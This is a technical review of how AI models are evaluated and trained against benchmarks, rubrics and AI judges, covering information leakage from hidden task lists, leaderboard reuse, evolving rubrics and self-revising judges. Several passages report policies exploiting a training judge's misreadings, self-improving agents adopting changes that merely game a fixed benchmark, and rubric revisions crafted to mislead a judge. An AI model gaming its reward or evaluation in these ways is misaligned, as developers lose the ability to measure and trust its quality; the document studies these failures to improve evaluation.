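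$$p_t(f)=\lambda_t\,\hat p_t(f)+(1-\lambda_t)\,\mu(f),\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

The leakage term $\lambda_t$ is the weight on what the developer has seen. With 400 tasks in $F$ and 4 shown per round, $\lambda_t$ is 0.09 after 10 rounds and 0.5 after 100. As $\lambda_t$ approaches 1, the developer trains for the hidden list almost as if the evaluator had published it. The distance between $p_t$ and $\mu$ can't exceed $\lambda_t$, so the earlier theorem limits the loss to $4B\lambda_t$.

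How fast the leak happens depends heavily on how firmly the developer holds its initial beliefs. The formula gives these beliefs the weight of 400 observations, one for each task in $F$. If the weight were only 40, the leakage term would reach 0.5 after 10 rounds instead of 100. Truong and colleagues' wording of the theorem gives the beliefs the weight of a single observation, which doesn't match their proof.

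### Correcting the list

To slow the leak, the evaluator can change the list. In each round it finds a gap, with larger gaps more likely to come to its attention, and moves a share $\rho$ of the list's total weight to that gap and similar tasks. If $q_t(f)$ is the weight of task $f$ in the list and $g_t$ is a set of weights concentrated around the gap, then

$$q_t(f)=(1-\rho)\,q_{t-1}(f)+\rho\,g_t(f)$$

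In the coding example, the list starts with half its weight on correctness, half on speed and none on security. If $\rho=0.1$ and each correction goes entirely to security, security's weight rises to 10%, 19%, 27% and then 34%. That is slightly more than the one third it should have, so the next correction goes to one of the other skills.

Corrections also make the developer's knowledge out of date. At a rate of 0.1, a tenth of what it has learned lapses each round, so the observations that still count never exceed $k/\rho$. The leakage term therefore levels off at $k/(k+\rho|F|)$:

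| Leakage term, with 400 tasks | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shown per round, no correction | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 shown per round, correction rate 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 32 shown per round, no correction | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 32 shown per round, correction rate 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

These figures don't depend on whether the corrections are any good. An evaluator that replaced a tenth of its list at random would get the same ones. The benefit of accurate corrections appears in a second limit on misalignment,

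$$(1-\rho)^t\sqrt{D_0/2}+\varepsilon$$

where $D_0$ measures how far the original list was from $\mu$. The first part shrinks as the evaluator fills the gaps. The second part, $\varepsilon$, remains because each correction concentrates on one area and can overshoot, as happened with security.

The smaller of the two limits applies. Truong and colleagues conclude that correction can eventually restore alignment. However, the leakage term levels off above zero and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.4 in their simulation, so neither limit falls to zero. Their proof supports the weaker claim that correction stops the problem from growing indefinitely.

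A corrected list is no longer fixed, so an assistant's score can change even if the assistant stays the same. The assistant in the first row of the coding example scores 0.71 on the original list but would score 0.47, a third less, on a list that weighted the three skills equally. The lower score is the better guide to its quality.

### The cost in score noise

A score from a few tasks is mostly luck, even though the table seems to favour showing as few as possible. If results on single tasks have variance $\sigma^2$ and the hidden list is much longer than $k$, the average over $k$ tasks has a variance of about $\sigma^2/k$. For a model that passes half of its pass-or-fail tasks, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so its score has a standard error of 25 percentage points with 4 tasks and about 9 with 32. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so neither 4 nor 32 tasks would be enough to rank them.

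Truong and colleagues add the two costs together and find the number of tasks that minimises the sum:

$$L(k)=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k}{k+\rho|F|},\qquad k^*=\frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|}-\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $\rho=0.1$ and 400 tasks, the best number is 3.4, but probably no one would choose a model based on three or four tasks. The number is so low because the formula counts a unit of variance as being as bad as a unit of misalignment, and a benchmark's users may disagree.

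The formula also did poorly in simulation. Truong and colleagues tested it with $\sigma=\sqrt2$, which is more noise than scores between 0 and 1 can have. At a correction rate of 0.01, it recommended about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. At a rate of 0.1, it recommended about 12, and the best number was 34, though they point out that a wide range of choices did nearly as well at this rate.

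An evaluator that can run the model on its own machines avoids much of this trade-off. It can use thousands of tasks and publish only the total.

### Simulations with MMLU-Pro and with a whole market

Truong and colleagues tried out the theory with data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They estimated eight underlying skills, and how much each question depends on them, from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions. They then ran a simulation with 400 tasks. The evaluator knew about four of the skills and had 90 tasks that needed only those skills, while the developer had a limited budget to divide among all eight.

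With a single evaluation, publishing more tasks could not raise quality above a limit set by the four known skills. Keeping tasks secret led to better models if the developer knew about more skills than the evaluator and had enough tasks of its own to train on. A developer that knew about all eight skills came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds without correction, misalignment kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator published more tasks. With correction rates of 0.1 and 0.2, misalignment rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was publishing many tasks and correcting the list slowly, which Truong and colleagues think describes many current benchmarks.

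The simulated effects went in the directions the theory predicts, but they were tiny. Misalignment stayed below about 0.007, on a scale where the best possible quality is roughly 0.5, so the theoretical limits seem to greatly overstate the danger. The simulation also can't show how real companies behave, because its players followed the theory's own rules, including the rule that the evaluator tends to find the largest gaps. Only the statistical pattern of the tasks came from MMLU-Pro. The four "unknown" skills all came from an existing benchmark, so they may have little in common with qualities that nobody has tested.

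In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, their customers, funders and a regulator. Replacing public tests with hidden ones narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. On a clinical benchmark, for example, the hidden test gave less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning. The companies were stronger at reasoning, so their scores rose even though customers were no better off. In the runs where the companies followed simple rules, at least 93% of the change came from the new scoring weights rather than from training. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether secrecy broadens training, but it does show the risk that a hidden test may not measure quite the same thing as the public test it replaces.

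Chen, Zhang and Hardt model several developers competing for rank. Under ordinary rules, this competition generally has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by training a little more for the benchmark. They propose that the evaluator give every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before testing it, which doesn't rely on secrecy. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. This makes narrow preparation much less worthwhile, but the evaluator needs permission to train the models. It also doesn't fill gaps in the benchmark's coverage, since they assume that the benchmark already measures the quality that matters.

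### Whether reports of gaps track real gaps

Correction only improves the list if the evaluator hears about real gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest that user complaints could provide this information. In their example, each user meets a task at random and complains with a probability proportional to $\delta_i$, the model's shortfall on that task. The share of complaints about task $i$ is then

$$P(i)=\frac{[\delta_i]_+}{\sum_j[\delta_j]_+}$$

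where $[\delta_i]_+$ counts only shortfalls and ignores tasks on which the model does better than necessary. If the coding assistant falls short by 0.3 on security and 0.1 on speed, 75% of complaints will be about security. The formula requires users to meet all tasks about equally often and to complain more about worse failures. Truong and colleagues call both conditions empirically supported, but they cite no studies for either.

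Both conditions seem doubtful. People notice slow code at once, but they may not discover a security flaw until somebody exploits it. If users notice every speed problem but only a tenth of the security problems, the share of complaints about security falls from 75% to 23%. If they notice no security problems, the evaluator never learns that the gap exists. Users also can't tell a neglected skill from a hard one, so some complaints will be about problems that no developer could have fixed.

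Ordinary users are unlikely to report some of the most serious gaps, such as a lack of questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or collusion with other AI systems. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found no questions on these topics when it compared public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI Act. A systematic audit, which Truong and colleagues list as another source of corrections, can find such gaps, but somebody has to write the list that the audit checks against.

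The developer may also influence the reports. In the game it can only choose a model, but a real company can also handle complaints itself or help pay for the benchmark. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies have more reason to shape benchmarks as the stakes rise. A developer that kept nine out of ten security complaints from reaching the evaluator would cause the same fall from 75% to 23%, while the evaluator continued to receive a steady supply of complaints about speed.

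Even accurate reports are of little use if the evaluator responds slowly. Truong and colleagues mention that HELM, a collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for a real benchmark, but 0.1 per round may be optimistic. If $\rho$ were 0.01, with 4 tasks shown per round, the leakage term would level off at 0.5 instead of 0.09.

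### The Ladder and the reuse of test sets

Earlier research on repeated testing studied a different kind of leak. In a machine-learning competition, participants submit many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise their score. Some of those changes help only because they happen to suit the items in the test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes significant overfitting of this kind as frequent on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions.

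Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. If $e(\theta_t)$ is the error rate of submission $t$ on the test set and $R_t$ is the published result, the rule is

$$R_t=\begin{cases} e(\theta_t)\text{, rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if } e(\theta_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A participant whose submission doesn't beat their previous best by a margin $\eta$ sees the old result again. With a margin of 0.01, the published error rate can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. The proof relies on each submission depending only on the results so far. Few updates allow few possible histories of results, and therefore few models that the participant could ever submit, so a large enough test set will probably estimate all their error rates accurately.

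With $n$ test items and $N$ submissions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(Nn)/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's can grow like $\sqrt{N/n}$. When Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, while the Ladder stayed fairly accurate. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the two produced almost the same ranking. Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder's protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

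Overfitting later proved milder than the theory allowed. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Each had one set of test items for the public scores during the competition and another for the final ranking. The two sets of scores agreed closely, and even among the best submissions, overfitting usually accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had unusual data, such as a public test set of only 90 items.

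Image recognition gave a similar result. When researchers collected new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to reuse of the test sets. Blum and Hardt had already proposed that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, which would explain such findings.

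This evidence concerns test items, not missing kinds of task. An assistant that ignores security would score just as well on fresh tests of correctness and speed, so neither the Ladder nor a new test set of the same kind would expose the gap that concerns Truong and colleagues.

Even for test items, this reassurance may not extend to modern benchmarks that report many scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that a single score produces few new records, but with ten scores many models can be the best under some weighting, and each new record reveals something about the test set. If the number of scores is fixed, the necessary test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of scores also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million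 submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the leaderboard revealed results for separate tasks, in 95% of trials the attacker came first on the reused test items but not on fresh ones. When it revealed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. It may occur more often with AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves than with human developers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that used a fixed benchmark this way often adopted changes that were not real improvements.

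## Rubrics rewritten while the model is being trained

In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator learns about gaps in its list from complaints and audits. A developer who trains a policy against a rubric can find gaps sooner, from the policy's own answers. Whoever writes the rubric before training has to guess which faults the policy will show, and some are hard to guess. In a small test reported in *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single request, to write a survey of research on how language models look things up before answering. Some of the answers contained Python code, which hardly anyone would think to forbid in a rubric for a literature survey.

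A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as training goes on. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so a criterion that every answer meets, or that every answer fails, has no effect on training. As the policy improves, more criteria stop having an effect. Training then depends on the remaining criteria, which may include ones that the judge misreads.

### How DR Tulu's rubrics evolve

DR Tulu is an open model with 8 billion parameters, first released in November 2025. It answers research questions by searching the web and scientific papers, then writing a long report with citations. Shao and colleagues trained it on about 9,000 questions, each with its own rubric, and let the rubrics change during training.

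Before training, a program searches the web for each question and passes the results to a language model, which writes the first criteria from them. About 4,000 of the questions already had rubrics, which the team kept as the starting point. The search makes the criteria more specific. About 56% of them state a particular fact the answer should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without a search. A policy can satisfy "discusses benchmarks" with a vague sentence, but "mentions benchmarks A and B" is harder to meet by accident. These first criteria are used throughout training.

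When a question comes up in training, the policy writes several answers. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the record of their searches and the existing rubric, then proposes up to five more criteria. It is instructed to look for what separates the better answers from the worse ones, and to add nothing if the rubric already covers it. A positive criterion describes a strength that the rubric has missed, which may be a fact the policy found in its searches. A negative criterion describes an actual mistake, not just the absence of a strength. One example is copying sources word for word so that the citations look precise.

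GPT-4.1-mini then gives each answer a score $J_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion $k$. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, each with a weight of 1. An answer that meets all three scores 1, even if it is full of irrelevant code. If GPT-4.1 adds a criterion against irrelevant code with a weight of −1, that answer's score drops to 2/3, the same as a code-free answer that meets only two of the positive criteria. The new criterion applies immediately, so it affects the scores of the answers that prompted it.

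In the test with the literature survey, a criterion of this kind appeared, and answers with code became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. That rubric had only one criterion, that the survey should mention the first paper on the subject. The test therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how much it would add to a serious rubric.

After each update, the system removes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a set number from the top. This keeps the rubric short and useful for training, but when space is limited, it can drop a criterion that catches a dangerous error in one answer and keep one that captures a trivial difference between half the answers and the rest. With eight answers, the first criterion would have a standard deviation of 0.33 and the second 0.5.

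The rule also discards a negative criterion once it has worked. When no answer contains code, all the answers score the same on that criterion and the rule drops it. If the code comes back, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. Because every question has its own rubric, a fault that GPT-4.1 finds in the answers to one question does not become a criterion for the others.

### Who writes the new criteria

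OnlineRubrics, another method from 2025, also relies on an outside model. According to *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model compares pairs of answers, turns the differences in quality into criteria, and adds them to a growing pool after removing duplicates. Shao and colleagues object that this model has no search results to draw on, so its criteria can only reshape what the policy already knows, whereas DR Tulu's can bring in new facts.

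EvoRubrics instead trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both start from the same Qwen3 model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. For every medical question, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each answer against each rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

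The rubric writer sees only the question, never the answers. It learns what to write from a reward of its own:

$$r=\tfrac14\,\big(r_{\text{spread}}+r_{\text{variety}}+r_{\text{likeness}}+r_{\text{usefulness}}\big)$$

Spread is the standard deviation of a rubric's scores across the four answers. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give about 0.22, and four identical scores give 0. Variety measures how much the criteria differ from one another. The other two parts, likeness and usefulness, depend on the rubric that physicians wrote for the same question in HealthBench. Likeness is the score DeepSeek gives for how closely the new rubric resembles the physicians' rubric. For usefulness, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the reward is the improvement in their score on the physicians' rubric.

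Spread, like DR Tulu's ranking, ignores whether a criterion adds or deducts points. Changing a criterion's points from +7 to −7 leaves its scores just as widely spread. Ding and colleagues reproduce a rubric from training for a question about which signs of a severe throat swelling are urgent. It deducts 7 points for listing specific medical signs and 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, but it also awards 8 points for specific examples of emergency warning signs. The likeness and usefulness rewards should discourage such contradictions, but they didn't prevent this one.

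MetaRubric, the system Fan and Yoon built in response to false credit, makes much smaller changes. The rubric stays fixed within each stage of training. Between stages, GPT-5.4-mini reads some of the policy's answers and may propose clearer wording, for example "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts the change only if it preserves the original requirement and raises agreement with reference verdicts by more than 2 percentage points on 20 held-out cases. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, by a factor of at most 1.2.

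MetaRubric's revisions can't add requirements, so they can correct a judge's misreadings but can't cover anything the original rubric missed. Its safeguards also aren't fully independent, because in the published set-up GPT-5.4-mini proposes the changes, reviews them, supplies the reference verdicts and scores the policy's answers, though in separate calls. A new wording might therefore pass because it makes the training judge agree with mistakes in the reference verdicts.

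In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise the rubric before training begins. Language models in their system, RubricArmor, look for seriously flawed answers that would still get full marks and rewrite the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. The rubric then stays fixed. In one example, about the capital of France, the original rubric checks only the city's name, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds the missing check. On one group of questions, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so most repairs seem to have sharpened existing criteria.

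| Method | Who writes the changes | Evidence for them | What happens to the old criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | Several current answers and their searches | The first ones stay, and later ones compete on spread |
| OnlineRubrics | A strong outside model | Pairs of current answers | They accumulate |
| EvoRubrics | A small model trained with the policy | Rewards for its earlier rubrics | It writes new rubrics each time |
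| MetaRubric | GPT-5.4-mini | Current answers and failure rates | Their wording and weights change, but not their requirements |
| RubricArmor | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the main tests | Flawed answers written before training | They change before training and then stay fixed |

### Results against fixed rubrics

When training DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues compared evolving rubrics with the initial, search-based criteria alone. The model trained with evolving rubrics scored up to 2 points higher on average across three benchmarks, and the gap widened as training went on. The test was fairly independent because people had written or checked the benchmarks' criteria, and the judges that applied them were different from the one used in training.

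The two-point gain is modest compared with the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, which raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research, a much more expensive system, scored about the same, at 64.9. Most of DR Tulu's improvement probably came from training against search-based rubrics, whether or not they changed.

EvoRubrics has the more striking result, because its opponent was a set of rubrics by physicians. Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 hard ones, where the measure is the percentage of the available points that an answer earns. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training on the physicians' rubrics gave 38.3% and EvoRubrics gave 42.3%. The difference was larger for the 4-billion-parameter model:

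| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench, hard questions | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers (the starting point for the rows below) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without any expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

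RaR-Medicine is another medical benchmark, with rubrics by language models, and FollowBench tests whether a model obeys every constraint in an instruction.

The 8.9-point gain on HealthBench is surprising because the test also uses physicians' rubrics, so it should favour a policy trained on them. The physicians' criteria in the test were independent of the trained rubric writer, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit DeepSeek's misreadings would therefore have kept its advantage in the test. The rival policy had the same opportunity but may not have used it equally. Scoring the saved answers again with a different judge could have settled this with little extra work. Each result also comes from a single run.

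Not all of the gain comes from revision, either. Rubrics from a writer that stayed frozen during training also beat the physicians' rubrics, though by less. Ding and colleagues suggest that the policy learns more easily from rubrics written by its own base model. A simpler explanation may be that each answer was scored on four rubrics, or about 40 criteria in total, which makes ties between answers less common and averages out some of the judge's errors.

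OnlineRubrics looks weak in the same experiments, scoring 8.0% on HealthBench with the smaller model and 37.7% with the larger one. The first figure is far below the 22.5% the smaller model scored before training, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. The experiments also used a competitor's version of OnlineRubrics, so it would be unfair to judge the method by these results.

How much MetaRubric helps depends heavily on what it is compared with. When Fan and Yoon froze the rubric's wording and weights, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench's hard questions fell by 3.2 points, from 13.0 to about 9.8. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric had reached 10.6, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, reached 13.3 without MetaRubric. The answers were judged by GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the one that revised the rubric, but from the same company.

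Another test used 500 biomedical questions from PubMedQA, which have known answers and so need no judge. MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points on three models. It beat the best of the other training algorithms by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, or nine, one and six questions.

RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics in advance. Three small Qwen models trained on its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 judged their answers. The weakest model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 24.3%, compared with 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics. For the strongest model, the figures were 42.4% and 41.7%. GPT-4.1 had not written the rubrics, but it is closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, which checked answers against them, and it is also the judge that Liu and colleagues' policy learned to fool. RubricArmor was not compared with rubrics revised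 during training, so it remains unclear whether anticipating faults works better than fixing them as they appear.

### What revision costs

Like any corrected list, an evolving rubric changes by design, so scores from different weeks of training aren't comparable. When harder criteria replace ones that every answer meets, an answer that fails the new criteria scores lower than it did before.

Changing the rubric during training doesn't harm the GRPO update, which compares answers scored with the same rubric at the same time, but it makes the reward harder for developers to interpret. A falling reward could mean a worse policy or a stricter rubric, and a rising one could mean that the latest criteria are easy. Shao and colleagues found that reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a run, but the run with the highest reward was not necessarily the best on the benchmarks. They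 suspect that policies partly adapted to the training judge's preferences. Developers who use evolving rubrics therefore also need a fixed test to see whether the policy is improving.

MetaRubric's final rubric worked poorly when reused as a fixed rubric. Fan and Yoon retrained their smaller text model on it from the start, and the model scored 9.0 on HealthBench's hard questions. The untrained model had scored 8.8, ordinary training on the original rubric 10.6, and full MetaRubric 13.0. Each result comes from one run, so the ranking could be luck, but it makes sense that criteria fitted to the mistakes a model makes late in training would suit an untrained model badly.

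Revision also addresses only the faults that somebody notices. Comparing answers reveals their differences, so a fault that they all share is easy to miss. If every answer relies on the same outdated guideline, comparison won't reveal it, and even if the rubric had a criterion against it, DR Tulu would prune that criterion because every answer would fail. This limitation matters for the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which answers as a whole grew longer and less accurate. A rubric writer could catch that early, while some answers were still short, but might have nothing to contrast once they had all become long. RubricArmor simulates faults instead of waiting for them to appear, but it is limited to those that a language model can generate.

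Training the policy and the rubric writer together from the same base model adds another risk. Ding and colleagues warn that the two may amplify shared biases, or that the criteria may become too narrow. The version of EvoRubrics without expert rubrics gives some sign of this. Its usefulness reward measures how much revision raises an answer's score on the generated rubric itself. The rubric writer could earn this reward by including a criterion that answers usually fail but can easily meet, such as a closing reminder to see a doctor. The policy's HealthBench score rose to 34.0%, but its scores on the other two benchmarks fell well below the original model's.

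Training on the physicians' fixed rubrics caused similar losses, so shared errors may not be the cause. Much of the loss had already occurred in the imitation stage. There is more direct evidence of narrowing in the rubric writer itself. When Ding and colleagues used its rubrics to choose between pairs of answers in other fields, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 53.8% on safety questions but fell from 54.0% to 45.2% on instruction-following. They attribute this to the emphasis on safety in the medical training data.

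Starting the rubric writer and the policy from the same model need not be harmful if the rubric writer stays frozen. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points on outside benchmarks, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Training the rubric writer and the policy together removes that stability and is slower. EvoRubrics took 60.5 hours for 500 steps, compared with 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics.

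Checking each revision against trusted verdicts can fail to limit these risks. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that rubric revisions chosen to mislead could preserve a judge's agreement with human preferences on a validation set while lowering it elsewhere, by up to 27.9 percentage points on harmlessness. MetaRubric's developers weren't trying to mislead, but their 20 held-out cases come from the same kind of material as the training questions, so the check can't detect a revision that makes judgments worse only on other kinds of material.

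## A judge that takes notes on its own verdicts

A judge can also revise its own criteria while it is in use. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Learning While Evaluating, in which the judge works through a queue of cases, criticises each of its verdicts, and turns the criticisms into instructions for later cases. Its weights stay the same, so everything it learns is in a few pages of text. The only feedback comes from the model that gave the verdict, whereas MemAlign, another system that gives a judge a memory, learns from experts' corrections.

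### How the notes change

Each case has a picture, a question about it and two answers, and the judge has to pick the better answer. If $M$ is the judge's standing instructions and $x_t$ is case number $t$, the loop is

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_t &= \text{Build}(M, x_t) && \text{write criteria for this case}\\
y_t &= \text{Judge}(P_t, x_t) && \text{pick an answer}\\
f_t &= \text{Feedback}(M, P_t, x_t, y_t) && \text{criticise the verdict}\\
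M &\leftarrow \text{Refine}(M, f_{t-3}, \dots, f_t) && \text{rewrite the instructions every four cases}
\end{aligned}
$$

The same language model carries out every step. In the feedback step, it scores its verdict from 1 to 5, marks it as confident or unsure, and writes one to three tips for the future. When the instructions pass 10,000 characters, the model shortens them by about half. Updating after every case cost more without clearly helping, and waiting eight cases between updates made the results worse.

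In one case, the picture shows five friends in a living room. The two descriptions are nearly identical, but one adds that there are snacks on the table. The judge that uses the same prompt for every case chooses that description because it has more detail. The note-taking judge has instructions to penalise details that the picture doesn't support. It lists what is visible, finds a candle but no food, and correctly chooses the other description.

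Running the full loop on every case takes a lot of computation, so Jwa and colleagues also built a selective version. It first judges each case twice with the fixed prompt, swapping the order of the answers. If the same answer wins both times, that verdict stands and the judge doesn't learn from the case. If the verdict changes, the case goes through the loop. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the verdict changed in 248 of 1,247 cases on the first benchmark, VL-RewardBench, and in 137 of 1,000 on the second, Multimodal RewardBench. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) uses a similar signal to improve multilingual judges, learning from cases where the verdict depends on the language.

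### Results on two benchmarks

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts with the answers in one random order. Consistency is the share of cases where the verdict survives a swap, and pair accuracy is the share where the judge is right in both orders. Cost is the amount of text the model reads and writes, compared with the unchanging judge. These are the results with GPT-4.1, averaged over three orders of the cases for the two judges that take notes:

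| Judge | Accuracy, first benchmark | Accuracy, second | Consistency, first | Consistency, second | Pair accuracy, first | Pair accuracy, second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging | 0.629 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.863 | 0.529 | 0.747 | 1.0× |
| New criteria for each case, no notes | 0.661 | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.865 | 0.529 | 0.742 | 2.5× |
| Full learning | 0.745 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 10.9× |
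| Selective learning | 0.676 | 0.836 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.648 | 0.808 | 3.9× |

The judge in the second row also writes criteria for each case but never updates its standing instructions, so comparing against it helps isolate the effect of the notes. Learning from every case raised accuracy by more than 8 points over that judge on the first benchmark but lowered it by 1.6 points on the second. On the second benchmark, the judge that takes notes also scored 0.9 points below the unchanging judge. That gap could be due to chance, but the notes clearly didn't help there.

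The difference may depend on how many errors the unchanging judge made, since a more accurate judge has fewer errors to correct and more good verdicts to spoil. Jwa and colleagues ran the loop separately on the cases where the unchanging judge had been consistent. On the first benchmark, the unchanging judge got 659 of 999 such cases right, and the note-taking judge got 733. On the second, the unchanging judge got 746 of 863 right, and the note-taking judge got 730.

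Selective learning avoids this danger by leaving the consistent verdicts alone, which also explains much of its high consistency. On the first benchmark, 0.801 of its 0.940 was guaranteed before the judge learned anything. When the note-taking judge handled every case, its consistency was only 0.805. But the notes did help with the difficult cases, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 76.2% on the 248 cases and from 45.3% to 67.2% on the 137 cases. The starting figures are close to 50% because a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places is right in only one of the two orders.

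Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started as a better judge, gained only 1.4 and 0.7 points from selective learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 23 and 28 points, but it started at 0.473 and 0.540, about the same as random guessing. Scores that low from a strong model suggest some other problem, perhaps verdicts in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

### The order of the cases

With full learning, the three orders gave accuracies of 0.713, 0.746 and 0.776 on the first benchmark. The best order gave about 79 more correct verdicts than the worst, on the same cases and with the same starting instructions. The judge drifts within a single queue, since its verdict on a piece of work depends partly on what it happened to see before.

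Jwa and colleagues regard the method as robust to order because the averages vary little. That conclusion is reasonable for selective learning with GPT-4.1, where accuracy on the first benchmark stayed between 0.674 and 0.680. It is less convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sent more than half of the cases through the loop and scored between 0.791 and 0.841 on the second benchmark. Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays the same, so full learning's pair accuracy of 0.727 in all three orders on the second benchmark doesn't mean that the judge was right about the same cases each time.

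An order effect can appear even without notes if a judge scores many items in one conversation. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise because, once a rejected proposal is removed from the batch, the remaining ones are slightly better on average. The rest looks like an effect of the previous verdict, and the other two models showed a similar pattern.

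Notes can carry such effects much further than the next item. Jwa and colleagues print one set of the judge's instructions before and after a single update. The update removes a tip to check each answer for calculation errors and adds others, including one about spatial relationships. The prompt for rewriting the instructions calls for new tips and forbids repetition, which may be why old ones disappear. If the next question involved arithmetic, the judge would have no explicit reminder to check the sums.

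Some of this drift may be correction, but the judge has no reliable way to check, because the loop never receives the correct answers. The feedback step looks at the picture again and may catch an oversight, but it also rewards a verdict for following the criteria, which the model wrote from its notes. A wrong lesson can therefore produce a wrong verdict and then help that verdict pass review.

### How one wrong lesson could spread

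In a constructed example, a judge compares answers to questions about photographs. An early photograph shows a tram in a narrow street, and the question is where it was taken. One answer is "Lisbon" and the other is "a city in Europe". A small sign on the tram shows that it is Lisbon, but the judge overlooks the sign and picks the vaguer answer. It overlooks the sign again when it reviews the verdict, and adds a note to penalise place names that the picture doesn't prove.

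After the next update, the judge compares two answers about a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" and "a large city". Its criteria now contain a warning about place names, so it chooses "a large city", though almost any other judge would choose "Paris". The verdict scores 5 out of 5 in the review because it followed the criteria, and the warning is broadened into a preference for general descriptions over specific ones. Later the judge is shown a thermometer and prefers "a high temperature" to the correct reading of 38.4 °C.

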